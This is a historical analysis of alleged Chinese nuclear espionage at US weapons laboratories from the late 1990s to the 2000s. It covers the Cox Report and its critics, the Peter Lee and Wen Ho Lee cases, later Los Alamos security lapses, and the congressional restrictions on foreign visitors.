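The committee had urged the government to assess the damage from the losses. CIA director George Tenet gave the task to Robert Walpole, the senior intelligence officer for nuclear programmes, whose team included weapons designers from all three laboratories. Walpole told the team to distinguish between what they knew, what they judged, what they were speculating about and what they could not know, according to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999). An outside panel led by retired admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed with it.

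Tenet released the main conclusions on April 21, 1999, and the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* reproduces them. The team was certain that China had obtained classified nuclear weapons information by espionage. China had at least basic design information on several modern re-entry vehicles, including the Trident II, which carries the W-88. It also had information on various weapon design concepts, including those of the neutron bomb.

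The team judged that espionage had "probably" accelerated China's development of future weapons by letting Chinese designers concentrate on promising approaches. It thought China was more likely to have used American information to guide its own work than to copy American warheads. The information could also help China put several independently aimed warheads on a future mobile missile. China had long been able to do this with its existing large missiles but had chosen not to.

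The team did not know how much information China had obtained altogether, whether it included blueprints or design documents, or whether China had shared any of it with other countries. The team also could not say how much of China's progress came from each of the possible sources it listed, which included espionage, contact with American and other foreign scientists, conferences, publications, leaks to the press, declassified documents and China's own research.

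Cox's committee and the intelligence agencies therefore agreed that China had stolen important secrets, but they differed over how much could be inferred from this. The agencies confirmed that the spying had probably sped up China's weapons development but did not say it had saved China years, and they saw no sign that it had yet led China to modernize its deployed strategic force. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anemic Arsenal Clouds China's Nuclear Threat*, an official said it was "very hard" to separate the American contribution from China's own efforts or from what it had learned elsewhere.

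The assessment also offers some support for the committee's concern about exchanges. CBS News reported at the time that the team believed China had gained valuable weapons information at public conferences and through scientific exchanges. But these contacts include Americans travelling to China and scientists of any nationality meeting at conferences in third countries, so the finding cannot show that admitting visitors to Los Alamos or Livermore caused a loss.

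In June 1999, a presidential advisory panel led by former senator Warren Rudman compared the rival accounts and favoured the intelligence agencies' version. The panel rejected both the claim that China had learned very little and the claim that it had nearly duplicated the W-88. It found "plausible inferences -- but not irrefutable proof" about the source and route of most of the alleged losses from the laboratories. It called DOE a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" and warned that Chinese services had become very good at eliciting information in ways that seemed innocent, which worked well on unprepared staff. It still wanted the foreign visitor programme to continue because of its value to American science.

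### The critics and the committee's reply

Spratt, a Democrat on the committee who had voted for its report, made some of the sharpest criticisms of it. In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he objected to the report's opening sentence, that China "has stolen design information on the United States' most advanced thermonuclear weapons". He replied that the only design information known to be lost concerned the W-70 and the W-88, and that the W-70 was not among the most advanced warheads. He argued that readers would wrongly conclude that China had the designs of all the warheads, when for the others it had obtained only classified facts such as the ratio of weight to yield.

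Spratt also attacked the sentence that put China's design information "on a par with our own". By his count, the United States had conducted 1,045 nuclear tests and built more than 30,000 weapons, while China had conducted fewer than 50 tests. The W-88 had thousands of parts and complicated electronics, which China would find hard to reproduce. Spratt quoted Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos when it developed the W-88, who doubted that any country would stockpile a weapon based on another's computer codes.

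Spratt said that the committee, in its haste, had relied on a few witnesses who lacked the technical background to judge how serious the losses were, and had not consulted the laboratories' weapons experts. He still accepted its basic finding that security and counterintelligence had failed and needed rebuilding.

Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had directed Stanford's linear accelerator centre and advised several presidents, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons in the Stanford critique. He too rejected the "on a par" sentence. He argued that China's existing weapons were considerably less advanced than American ones, and that it could not field a truly new design without tests, which it had promised to stop. More broadly, he complained that the committee never separated what China had stolen from what it could have read in public sources or worked out for itself, so readers could not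 judge the claim that espionage had saved China years. Panofsky was right that the committee published no support for that claim, but the intelligence agencies thought espionage had probably sped up China's weapons development.

Parts of the public report were wrong, or at least misleading. The committee stated that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three types. It named three American computer codes that China had acquired, which Panofsky identified as reactor engineering codes available around the world. In a footnote to its chapter on warhead theft, the committee cited a US-Chinese meeting on high-energy physics as an example of an exchange that China might exploit. Panofsky, who had been there, wrote that the episode was about money for China's basic physics research.

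Panofsky was less persuasive on security. The committee had written that counterintelligence at the laboratories failed to meet "even minimal standards", and he called this meaningless because the committee never defined the standards. But DOE's new counterintelligence director had used almost the same words in November 1998, and Panofsky conceded that the programmes seemed inadequate.

Panofsky objected to what he described as an allegation that essentially all Chinese visitors had orders to collect restricted information, and he saw no evidence for it. Chinese officials probably questioned scientists after their trips, he wrote, but American officials did the same with Americans who had been to China. His own hosts in China, including those at the weapons academy, had answered his questions at least as freely as American scientists answered Chinese visitors. This is a fair point about double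 standards, but it doesn't refute the committee's theory. Under that theory, China would assemble a mosaic of intelligence by routinely questioning returning scientists, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, criticized the chapter on Chinese politics, where the committee had written that the Communist Party's "main aim for the civilian economy" was to support modern weapons and the army. The committee based this claim on a slogan known as the Sixteen Character policy. Johnston showed that the policy applied to state-owned arms factories, which produced about 5 percent of China's industrial output, and encouraged them to make civilian goods to cover their losses. The committee also cited two articles of China's constitution as evidence of the party's supremacy over all other bodies, but neither article mentions the party.

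This dispute affects how a laboratory should treat Chinese visitors. If the party directed everything in China towards military strength, a laboratory could reasonably treat any Chinese scientist as an intelligence collector. Johnston described rival ministries that bargained with one another and often worked at cross purposes, which makes such a general presumption hard to defend. The House Select Committee's chapter, *PRC Acquisition of U.S. Technology*, also acknowledged that much of what China tried to acquire raised no security concern. But Johnston's argument gives little reassurance about a delegation from the weapons academy, which would be interested in American warheads however Chinese politics worked.

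Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied to the Stanford group that the report was "factually accurate" and that almost all its important findings were based on classified information. In his view, the critics were trying to foster debate and repeat their own opinions about relations with China.

Rostow had a point about secrecy, and the Stanford group had itself acknowledged that some of the evidence might be classified. But classified evidence could not justify the statement about the neutron bomb, which was false on the public record. Like the critics, Walpole's team reached more cautious conclusions than the Cox Report. It had access to the most sensitive intelligence and would not confirm that China had blueprints.

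Two days after the Cox Report was published, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said, "China has never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country," according to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage*. Chinese officials argued that ample information on American weapons was openly available. In July the government published a longer rebuttal, in which it acknowledged mastering the neutron bomb and warhead miniaturization but said it had done so through its own efforts.

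Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had taken part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists, gave some support to the last claim. Chinese scientists told him, though they had an obvious interest in doing so, that they had begun work on miniaturized warheads in the 1970s and had been held back by a lack of supercomputers until a successful test in September 1992. The blanket denial is hard to reconcile with Peter Lee's guilty plea, and the American damage assessment allows for both theft and serious Chinese research.

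### How each loss is supposed to have happened

The argument over how much China gained drew attention away from how the information got out, which mattered more for the laboratories' visitor rules. The table summarizes the public record on each of the main alleged losses.

| Alleged loss | When | Route in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| W-70 neutron bomb design | Late 1970s | Suspected insider at Livermore, never charged |
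| W-88 design information | 1984–1988 | No known source |
| Classified details of other long-range missile warheads | 1984–1988 | No known source |
| Laser fusion research | 1985 | Los Alamos employee lecturing in China, who admitted it |
| Further neutron bomb information | Mid-1990s | No known source, and the loss itself is uncertain |
| Submarine detection research | 1997 | Contractor's employee lecturing in China, who admitted it |
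| A hint about a nuclear weapons problem | Undated | Laboratory scientist on an exchange visit to China |
| Weapons computer codes | Uncertain | Insider copied them to an unclassified system, with no evidence that China received them |
| Losses in meetings between laboratories | Undated | Details classified |

No entry identifies a foreign visitor as the person who took the information. The two admitted losses were both disclosures Peter Lee made in China. The hint was also given there. Chinese scientists pressed an American for the solution to a weapons-related problem, and instead of refusing, he or she offered an analogy, then immediately saw that they had understood and that it had revealed too much. This kind of elicitation could also have happened at Los Alamos, but the setting probably made refusal harder. The committee described Chinese hosts who paid for travel, arranged visits to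 ancestral homes, and followed banquets and heavy drinking with technical questions. Escorts and background checks for visitors to the laboratories could not have prevented these disclosures.

The loss of W-88 information did the most to discredit the laboratories, and a visitor could have been involved, since Chinese scientists visited the weapons laboratories in the 1980s. But the walk-in's document dates from 1988, so China had the information before the large increase in visitors that worried GAO in the 1990s. Spratt once gave the period of the theft as 1984 to 1992, but the years after 1988 do not fit the document's date.

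The mid-1990s neutron bomb case is even less clear. The committee wrote that China had stolen the information from a US weapons laboratory. Spratt said the evidence was a single piece of intelligence of unknown reliability. The Congressional Research Service found that the government reportedly had no evidence that any weapons laboratory was involved.

Joe Lockhart, the White House spokesman, said in May 1999 that he could not point to a case in which investigators knew what had been stolen, who had taken it, where it came from and where it went. He apparently overlooked the Peter Lee case, but his statement was true of the warhead inquiry. The Congressional Research Service noted that the visitor programme was reportedly not the main concern in the public cases, where the suspects were American scientists.

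The best evidence that foreign visits led to losses is secondhand or secret. The Wisconsin Project (2017), a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, cites GAO for the claim that China obtained sensitive information during officially approved visits to the weapons laboratories. But sensitive information need not be classified, and neither of GAO's main audits documented a theft by a visitor. The examples the committee withheld may be stronger. Panofsky wrote that the committee had not tied any specific loss to open scientific exchanges. That is true of the losses it described in public, but it claimed to have such cases in its classified report. Outsiders cannot tell whether the exchanges in those cases took place in New Mexico, California or China.

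The table is also more likely to include losses that the person responsible noticed or admitted. The FBI investigated Peter Lee for years without finding incriminating evidence and learned what he had done only when he confessed. The scientist who offered the analogy noticed the mistake immediately. If someone at Los Alamos gave a visitor a similar hint and never noticed, that loss would not appear in the table.

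## 1997 to 2007: the espionage cases and the security failures at Los Alamos

Between 1997 and 2000, prosecutors won convictions against two scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, Peter Lee and Wen Ho Lee. The two men were not related, and prosecutors charged neither with espionage. Los Alamos also had three security scandals between 2000 and 2006. As far as the public record shows, no foreign visitor took secrets in any of these cases, although a visit gave the FBI its best lead on Wen Ho Lee.

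### Peter Lee's disclosures in China

Peter Lee, a physicist born in Taiwan, did classified research at Livermore and Los Alamos. In 1991 he joined TRW, a defence contractor, where he worked on tracking submarines by radar. Daniel Sayner of the FBI's Los Angeles office described the investigation of Lee in hearings published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Peter Lee Case* (2001).

On January 9, 1985, a Chinese scientist met Lee in a Beijing hotel room and told him that China was a poor country and needed his help. The scientist admitted his questions were about classified matters, but said Lee could answer by moving his head. He then drew a hohlraum, a tiny container used in fusion experiments to turn laser light into X-rays that crush a pellet of fuel. Lee told him what a hohlraum looked like and where the pellet sat. The next day, Lee went to another hotel and answered questions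 from a group of scientists for about two hours. He drew diagrams, gave them numbers, and described problems the United States was having with its weapons simulations. This was much more direct than elicitation, because Lee knew from the start that he was being asked for secrets.

In May 1997 Lee lectured on his submarine work at a Chinese nuclear weapons institute. The FBI had been investigating him since 1991 and had him under surveillance. When agents interviewed him in June, he said he had held no technical discussions and had paid for the trip himself. A Chinese scientist had actually paid, and Lee asked that scientist for receipts showing that Lee had paid in cash, which he then gave to the FBI. In October he failed a polygraph test and then confessed on videotape to the 1985 disclosures. He said he had wanted to bring China's scientific abilities closer to those of the United States.

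Foreign visits played only a small part in Lee's case. He admitted that he had failed to report personal contact with several Chinese scientists who visited the United States in 1993 and 1994. He was working for TRW by then, and Sayner's chronology does not place any of the meetings at a national laboratory. The visits may have helped maintain a relationship that began in China, but a laboratory could have checked all of its own visitors without learning of that relationship.

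In December 1997 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of disclosing national defence information and one of making false statements. A judge gave him a suspended five-year prison term, a year in a halfway house, three years' probation and 3,000 hours of community service. The government had not pushed for much more. According to the Congressional Research Service, DOE had declassified the laser information in 1993, and the Navy did not want to discuss the radar technology in open court. Senator Arlen Specter, who led the hearings, complained that prosecutors had made the plea deal before anyone had fully assessed the damage from the submarine disclosures.

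Before Lee was sentenced, seven prominent Chinese scientists protested in a letter that he had not discussed classified information. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Scientists Defend Southland Spy* described the letter as an apparent attempt by the Chinese government to discredit the investigation. The scientists' claim is hard to reconcile with Lee's confession. DOE later declassified the laser research, which suggests that the lasting harm was limited but doesn't clear Lee, because the research was secret when he disclosed it.

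### Espionage attempts against travelling staff

Other laboratory employees were targeted abroad. In 2000 GAO reported about 75 documented espionage attempts since 1995 against travelers from the three weapons laboratories and Oak Ridge, a DOE laboratory in Tennessee. The attempts occurred during some 1,500 trips to countries on DOE's sensitive list. They included surveillance, searches and offers of sex in exchange for information, according to Orr's *GAO: Energy must better guard travelers' data*.

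Several attempts involved laptops that travellers had left in their hotel rooms. One traveller came back from an overnight trip to find that someone had cracked his computer's casing while trying to open it. Another woke in the night to his computer beeping because someone had used it and left it on until the battery ran down. That computer held no sensitive information.

GAO's figure is unreliable as a rate because the four laboratories recorded incidents in different ways and could record only what travellers noticed and reported. One trip could also produce several incidents, so the figure does not mean that a spy approached one traveller in 20. GAO also counted attempts rather than losses. It had made no similar count of approaches by visitors inside the laboratories, so the figure cannot show that sending scientists abroad was riskier than receiving foreign ones.

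Foreign travel was probably a greater risk than hosting visitors, though. A laboratory that receives a delegation chooses the rooms, the agenda and the escorts. When its scientist travels, the hosts can choose all of these and may also have access to his hotel room. GAO recommended better briefings before trips and debriefings afterwards. Peter Lee's case shows the weakness of relying on debriefings, since he lied on his post-travel questionnaire.

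### The earlier Livermore case

The FBI investigated the suspected neutron bomb leak from Livermore under the code name "Tiger Trap". The suspect, a laboratory scientist born in Taiwan, lost his job after a two-year investigation, but prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge him. China allegedly used the information to build a neutron bomb that it tested in 1988, and allegedly passed it to Pakistan. Public accounts don't establish how the information left Livermore and don't mention a foreign visitor.

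The case caused Livermore more trouble in 2003. The FBI agent who had led the investigation had retired in 1993 and taken a counterintelligence job at the laboratory. He resigned in April 2003, the day after the arrest of Katrina Leung, an FBI informant whom the bureau suspected of also working for Chinese intelligence. He had reportedly had a relationship with her, and she had allegedly told China in 1990 about the Livermore investigation. Leung pleaded guilty in 2005 to lying to the FBI and to a tax offence, and prosecutors never charged her with espionage. Livermore said the FBI had told it nothing to suggest a loss of classified information. Still, the people who assess foreign visitors are insiders too, and they know which colleagues are under suspicion.

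### Wen Ho Lee and the 1994 delegation

The FBI was tapping the Livermore suspect's telephone in December 1982 when Wen Ho Lee called him. Lee, also born in Taiwan, had become a US citizen in 1974 and joined Los Alamos in 1978. By 1982 he was working on computer codes in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons. Lee told the suspect he thought he could find out who had informed on him, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001).

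When the FBI questioned Lee a year later, he denied knowing the man or calling him. After learning that the FBI had proof of the call, Lee said he had thought the man was in trouble for helping researchers in Taiwan, as Lee himself had done. Lee had sent Taiwan's representative office in Washington unclassified documents that were under export controls and stamped to forbid release to foreigners. The FBI used Lee to approach the Livermore suspect, gave Lee a polygraph test that it considered satisfactory, and closed his case in March 1984, and he kept his clearance.

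Lee came to the FBI's attention again in 1994 because of an official visit to Los Alamos by a Chinese delegation. He arrived uninvited at a briefing for the delegation, and Hu Side, China's leading bomb designer, greeted him warmly. *The Making of a Suspect* (Purdy, 2001), a New York Times review of the case, reported that this surprised laboratory officials. Lee had never reported meeting Hu on his trips abroad, although DOE required him to report such meetings. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted an account in which the Chinese scientist made clear to others in the room that Lee had helped China's nuclear programme. The FBI opened a preliminary inquiry that April.

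An indices check on Hu could have confirmed that he designed nuclear weapons, but it could not have revealed that he knew a man in X Division. Laboratory officials found out only because the two men greeted each other during the visit while others watched. The greeting is better evidence of an undisclosed acquaintance than of spying, because a careful intelligence officer would avoid embracing a secret source in front of the source's colleagues.

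When DOE looked for the source of the W-88 information, it wanted to know which Los Alamos employees had dealt with Chinese delegations in the 1980s. The laboratory's records were too poor to produce a list, according to an August 1999 statement by Senators Thompson and Lieberman. Investigators had to rely mainly on records of who had travelled to China. A laboratory that records only its visitors' names will have the same problem, because the names don't show which employees the visitors met.

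The FBI made little use of the 1994 lead. Lee had allegedly helped Chinese scientists with computer codes and software, but nobody examined his computer. In 1993 a Los Alamos system for detecting unusual computer use had flagged him for moving very large amounts of data, but nobody told the FBI. DOE officials later pointed out that the system flagged about 180 users a week, though a counterintelligence officer could still have checked the list for people already under investigation. In November 1995 the FBI closed its inquiry to avoid interfering with DOE's search for the W-88 source.

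### The copied files

Lee had been copying secret files since 1993. The Los Alamos computer network had a secure part for classified work and an open part that users could reach from outside the laboratory. According to *Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000), a joint statement by the attorney general and the director of the FBI, Lee gathered weapons files in the secure part and saved them with a command that labelled them unclassified. He then sent them to the open part through a machine that scientists used to transfer unclassified work.

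Lee had no tape drive, so he borrowed the computer of a colleague outside X Division and copied most of the files to nine portable tapes. By 1997 the laboratory allowed scientists to attach tape drives directly to secure computers, and he made a tenth tape with newer data on nuclear testing. The files totaled about 800 megabytes, equivalent to more than 400,000 pages. Copying them took him nearly 40 hours over 70 days, so it was not an accident. Anyone who obtained his password could have read the files on the open network from anywhere.

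The government did not discover any of this until 1999. In December 1998, a DOE contractor gave Lee a polygraph test, during which he admitted for the first time that Chinese weapons scientists had approached him in 1988 for classified information. The examiners told the FBI that he had passed. FBI experts later judged the charts inconclusive at best, but by then the bureau had considered closing the case. Lee later told investigators that the tapes had been in his office on the day of the test.

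Los Alamos removed Lee's access to X Division after he admitted these contacts. He tried to get back in 18 times over the next seven weeks, once at 3:30 a.m. on Christmas Eve. The computer help desk did not know he had lost access for security reasons, and it reactivated his account when he asked. He then began deleting the files. In March 1999 he agreed to a search of his office, where agents found a printed list of what he had copied.

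Lee told the FBI that he had helped Chinese scientists solve a mathematical problem, and conceded that the solution could easily be used in developing nuclear weapons. He denied giving them anything classified. The evidence showed that he had copied secrets, hidden contacts and tried to remove the traces, but not that anyone else had received the tapes.

### Fifty-nine counts and a plea to one

The government handled Lee so badly that many people came to see him as a victim. On March 7, 1999, an FBI interrogator reminded him that the United States had executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for espionage. He lost his job the next day. In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data.

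At Lee's bail hearing, Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands. Judge James Parker kept Lee in jail, where he spent nine months in solitary confinement and wore shackles outside his cell. Prosecutors argued that without such restrictions he might send a coded message about the tapes, perhaps in a harmless-sounding phrase like "Uncle Wen says hello". Reno and Freeh defended the conditions, noting that Lee had met his lawyers for up to six hours a day on more than 90 days.

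The prosecution then ran into trouble. The lead FBI agent admitted that he had testified incorrectly about what Lee told the colleague whose computer he borrowed. A ruling by Parker would have forced the government to reveal nuclear secrets at a trial. Defence experts, who had not seen the tapes, claimed that much of the material was already public. Reno and Freeh maintained that the data in the files was secret, but the Congressional Research Service wrote that it had not been classified at the time.

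On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, and Judge Parker released him after 278 days in custody. Parker apologized to him. "I feel I was led astray last December by the Executive Branch," he said, adding that the government had embarrassed the entire nation.

Reno and Freeh stood by all 59 counts. They said they had accepted the deal because it required Lee to answer questions under oath, which gave them the best chance of finding seven missing tapes. Just before the plea, Lee had revealed that he had made copies of the tapes, so the number could be 14 or more. But Reno and Freeh's account of the danger is hard to reconcile with the government's earlier conduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that officials left Lee at liberty for nine months after discovering that he had copied files, and never sought permission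 to monitor his communications electronically. The tapes were still missing in December 2001.

By September 1999, the government had quietly separated Lee's copying from the W-88 investigation. Lee has always denied giving information to China. Specter's subcommittee had failed to reach bipartisan agreement on a report when he told the Senate, in *Reports On The Cases Of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (Specter, 2001), that nobody would ever know beyond a reasonable doubt whether Lee was a spy, although he thought there was substantial evidence that Lee was. His evidence was mainly Lee's lies, contacts and copying, which would justify an investigation but do not prove that Lee gave the files to anyone.

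### The official review

Reno had asked Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, to review the investigation. His group, the Attorney General's Review Team, finished its report in May 2000, and the Justice Department released a heavily censored version in December 2001. The report's *Executive Summary* (2000) concluded that the FBI's work on Lee from 1994 onwards was flawed in "virtually every material respect". For much of that time, the case was the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence programme, and until 1999 the FBI never had more than one agent actively working on it.

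The team especially criticized the failure to limit Lee's access. The FBI at first wanted him to keep it so that he would not suspect anything. In August 1997 Freeh told DOE that it no longer needed to preserve Lee's access for the sake of the investigation, but DOE did nothing until December 1998. Throughout this time Lee had unmonitored access to a vault containing 50,000 classified documents and to X Division's secure computers. He made his tenth tape in 1997, while he was the main suspect in an espionage investigation.

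Bellows's team also blamed DOE for misleading the FBI. A panel of weapons experts had concluded that China had obtained a limited amount of classified information. DOE exaggerated this finding and told the FBI that Lee was the only person its inquiry had found with the opportunity, motivation and legitimate access to leak it. In the chapter *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, the team wrote that the inquiry "should have been a sieve" that produced several suspects but became a funnel that produced only Lee and his wife. The FBI then failed to investigate other employees who, according to DOE's list, had access to the information and had traveled to China.

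Critics believed that Lee's ethnicity explained this. According to a press article in FAS's *September 2000 News* (2000), Robert Vrooman, the former counterintelligence chief at Los Alamos, said that DOE's intelligence head, Notra Trulock, had complained about the number of Asian Americans in X Division. Vrooman also said that Trulock had listed a dozen suspects, half of them Asian. The review team found no evidence of racial bias. It concluded that DOE had focused on Lee because he was already under suspicion, and his name appeared in the records of the W-88 case months before the formal inquiry began.

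This explanation fits the chronology, since the FBI had investigated Lee in 1982 and 1994 because of things he had done. But it does not fully answer the complaint, because a search for suspects among people with contacts in China will turn up a disproportionate number of Chinese Americans, whatever the investigators' motives.

The 1994 visit exposed a real problem, because Lee had hidden his relationship with a Chinese weapons designer and was copying secret files. But the suspicion it created also helped make him the main suspect in the loss of the W-88 information, for which there was no good evidence against him. When the FBI asked the Justice Department in 1997 to seek a surveillance warrant, it left out two facts about a "critical 1994 incident", apparently the delegation's visit, that might have persuaded the department's lawyers to agree. Bellows's team thought the lawyers should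 have agreed anyway on the evidence they had, but added that the application repeated DOE's false account of the W-88 loss.

### Missing drives, imaginary disks and a drug raid

Los Alamos had another embarrassment in May 2000, while Lee was in jail. As a wildfire approached the laboratory, staff went to secure two hard drives in an X Division vault and found them missing. The drives held classified information for the emergency team that responds to nuclear threats, including how to disarm weapons. They turned up in June behind a photocopier. The FBI closed its inquiry in January 2001 without charges, and no evidence emerged that a foreigner had taken them. The incident mainly led to a large investigation and a further loss of confidence in the laboratory. Reno and Freeh also counted it among their reasons for settling with Lee, because his lawyers could have used it to argue that security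 at Los Alamos was lax.

The most expensive scandal, in 2004, involved no foreigners. That July, staff taking inventory at Los Alamos could not find two classified computer disks, and a laser injured a student's eye in a separate accident. The laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, stopped nearly all work, and some of it did not resume for months. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Staff had prepared barcode labels and entered them in the inventory but had never attached them to disks. The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost about $120 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that had overseen the weapons laboratories since 2000, estimated about $370 million.

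The inventory errors also weakened security. If a laboratory's records list disks that don't exist, staff cannot quickly tell a theft from a clerical mistake, and managers may start to assume that every report of a missing disk is a clerical mistake.

In October 2006, police in Los Alamos found classified files from the laboratory at a trailer home during a drug investigation, some on paper and some on portable drives. A young woman had taken them home from her job with a laboratory contractor, where she scanned old classified documents into a computer archive. She said she had wanted to catch up on her work. In 2007 she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. Investigators found no evidence that she had given the files to anyone, and no sign of foreign involvement.

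The consequences were more serious for her superiors. The energy secretary removed the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration in January 2007, citing security failures, and in July DOE proposed fines of $3.3 million against the laboratory's past and present operators. Stricter rules for foreign visitors would not have stopped the archivist or Wen Ho Lee, who both had security clearances and a way to copy files to portable media.

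## 1999 to 2017: access is restricted, exchanges with China end, and rules loosen again

Congress imposed stricter visitor rules in October 1999, although they would not have stopped Wen Ho Lee. It closed the non-public parts of the weapons laboratories to visitors from sensitive countries until security officials vouched for the visitor programme, and it made background checks compulsory. An exchange between China and the same laboratories had taken years to set up, but China had already pulled out by then. Over the following decade, DOE relaxed many of the rules under its own control.

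### The advisory board's report and a new agency

On March 18, 1999, ten days after Lee lost his job, President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a group of outside advisers, to examine security at the weapons laboratories. The board assigned the work to a four-member panel led by Warren Rudman, which interviewed more than 100 people in 90 days. The panel concluded that DOE embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst".

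The panel had few complaints about the fences and guards. Los Alamos owned more than four weapons for each armed officer. The weak points were computers, clearances and counterintelligence. The panel argued that a foreign agent didn't need to fight his way in, because he could get a visitor's pass and talk to people.

DOE also knew little about who its visitors were. In 1986 its own reviewers found hardly any data on the number of foreign nationals at the weapons laboratories. By 1992 DOE had a visitor database, but it did not link one laboratory's records to another's, so a counterintelligence officer at Livermore could not use it to check whether a prospective visitor had also been to Los Alamos. The laboratories often ignored the database and wrote their own programs.

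The panel doubted that DOE could reform itself. The department had gone through nine secretaries in 22 years, and its staff had learned to wait for each reformer to leave. After Clinton's 1998 directive on counterintelligence, DOE took more than a year to send the laboratories an implementation plan. In mid-1999 foreign nationals living off-site could still dial into one weapons laboratory's unclassified network unmonitored. An employee could still copy secret weapons data to a tape, as Lee had, and walk out with it.

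The panel proposed moving the weapons work to a new agency, either a largely self-governing part of DOE or a fully independent body like NASA. The agency's head of counterintelligence would also run the visitor programme. Congress chose the first option and created the National Nuclear Security Administration, which opened on March 1, 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The new agency did not bring the clear chain of command the panel wanted. John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, led a commission on science and security at DOE between 2000 and 2002. He wrote in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the reforms after the Los Alamos scandals had made DOE's management problems "dramatically worse". DOE now had two counterintelligence programmes, one for the department and one for the new agency, and their officers reported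 to different chiefs. Hamre thought this split up information that counterintelligence officers needed to see in one place.

Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, also planned polygraph tests for employees with access to sensitive information. DOE accepted the idea only after the national security adviser and the CIA director intervened. The tests were at least aimed at employees, and Peter Lee was an employee when he made the disclosures he admitted. But polygraphs had a mixed record in the recent cases, since Peter Lee confessed after failing one but Wen Ho Lee's examiners had passed him. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argued that lie detectors and limits on international cooperation threatened American security more than they improved it.

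### The moratorium and the background-review law

Congress put the visitor restrictions in the same defence law that created the new agency. From November 4, 1999, the energy secretary could not admit any citizen or agent of a sensitive country to the non-public parts of Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia. Under the U.S. Code, this moratorium would last until January 3, 2000, or until 45 days after Congress received certifications from DOE's counterintelligence director, the director of the FBI and the head of the CIA, whichever came later.

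Each of these officials had to certify four things about the visitor programme:

- It complied with DOE's own rules on protecting sensitive information.
- It complied with presidential directives on the same subject.
- It had adequate protections against the accidental release of secrets.
- It did not pose an undue risk to national security.

The condition was hard to meet because it gave a veto to agencies that had criticized the programme for years. An FBI director who signed would also share the blame for any later loss.

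The secretary could waive the moratorium for a particular person or delegation if the visit served national security. The secretary could delegate this power only to DOE's counterintelligence director, so the laboratories lost the approval power DOE had given them in the 1990s. Each month the secretary had to send four congressional committees a classified list of the people who had received waivers, with a detailed justification and a note of whether a background check had found anything negative.

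Foreign employees and assignees who were already at DOE on October 5, 1999 could stay if they had been through a background check. This provision and the exemption for nuclear security work with former Soviet states protected much of the existing contact with Russia. Congress wrote no general exemption for arms control exchanges.

The background-review requirement had no end date. It applied to every citizen or agent of a sensitive country who entered a non-public area, regardless of the visit's length or subject. This ended the arrangement under which Los Alamos and Sandia had skipped most checks since 1994. Congress also tied the requirement to DOE's sensitive countries list as it stood on January 1, 1999, so DOE could not narrow the requirement by removing countries, as it had in 1994, but the requirement also would not cover any country added later.

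But Congress defined the review as only an indices check. It urged the agencies to finish each check within 15 days but did not require it. DOE's own target in 1999 was 10 days, but actual delays were far longer, according to the National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999).

Richardson's own advisers had recommended more selective rules. In June 1999, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Working Group on Foreign Visits and Assignments* (1999) proposed separate rules for visitors and assignees. It recommended requiring a completed check on every assignee from a sensitive country, even at laboratories with no classified work, because assignees stay for months and get to know the staff and equipment. It also proposed exempting Berkeley Lab from advance checks on short visits. Congress instead required the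 same check for short visits and long assignments, but only at the three weapons laboratories.

The working group's distinction makes sense if the main danger is a relationship that develops over time, but less so if a foreign service mainly wants to pick out targets, which counterintelligence officials had told GAO it could do on a short visit.

The working group also reported that it had heard of no case of espionage by a visitor or assignee. This is hard to reconcile with the classified cases that officials had described to GAO in 1997, unless those cases involved foreign employees or were never proven to be spying. The group also wrote that nationals of sensitive countries never entered the areas of the weapons laboratories where classified work took place. It was probably too trusting on this point, because the director of Los Alamos had told Congress otherwise eight months earlier.

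### The laboratory exchange with China

American and Chinese weapons scientists had visited each other in the 1980s, when their governments both opposed the Soviet Union. The visits had no particular subject, and the Americans mainly wanted to learn about China's weapons programme, which they knew little about. The visits stopped after the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989.

A second round of exchanges, the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program, began in 1994. The United States wanted China to join a treaty banning nuclear tests, and it worried that Chinese organizations were supplying nuclear technology to Pakistan. China had taken little part in Cold War arms control talks, so few of its weapons scientists had worked on treaty verification. The fullest defence of the programme comes from a participant, Marco Di Capua, who handled Chinese affairs in Livermore's arms control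 group. It appears as a chapter in the Stanford critique by Johnston and colleagues.

In February 1994, six senior officials from China's nuclear complex toured the three weapons laboratories. At Livermore they discussed environmental clean-up, the laboratory's links with industry, and arms control. The Los Alamos visit was apparently the one during which Hu Side greeted Wen Ho Lee, although Di Capua does not mention it. In January 1995 the American laboratory directors proposed a joint programme to China's nuclear weapons academy, which accepted.

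The two sides worked on export controls, atmospheric modelling, ways to verify a test ban, and protecting and accounting for nuclear materials. Their main achievement was a demonstration that opened on July 21, 1998, at a civilian nuclear institute about 45 kilometres from Beijing. Scientists from both countries used working equipment to show Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to guard and track nuclear material, and wrote a handbook on the subject in English and Chinese. The programme was small, paying at its peak for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. Each country covered its own costs.

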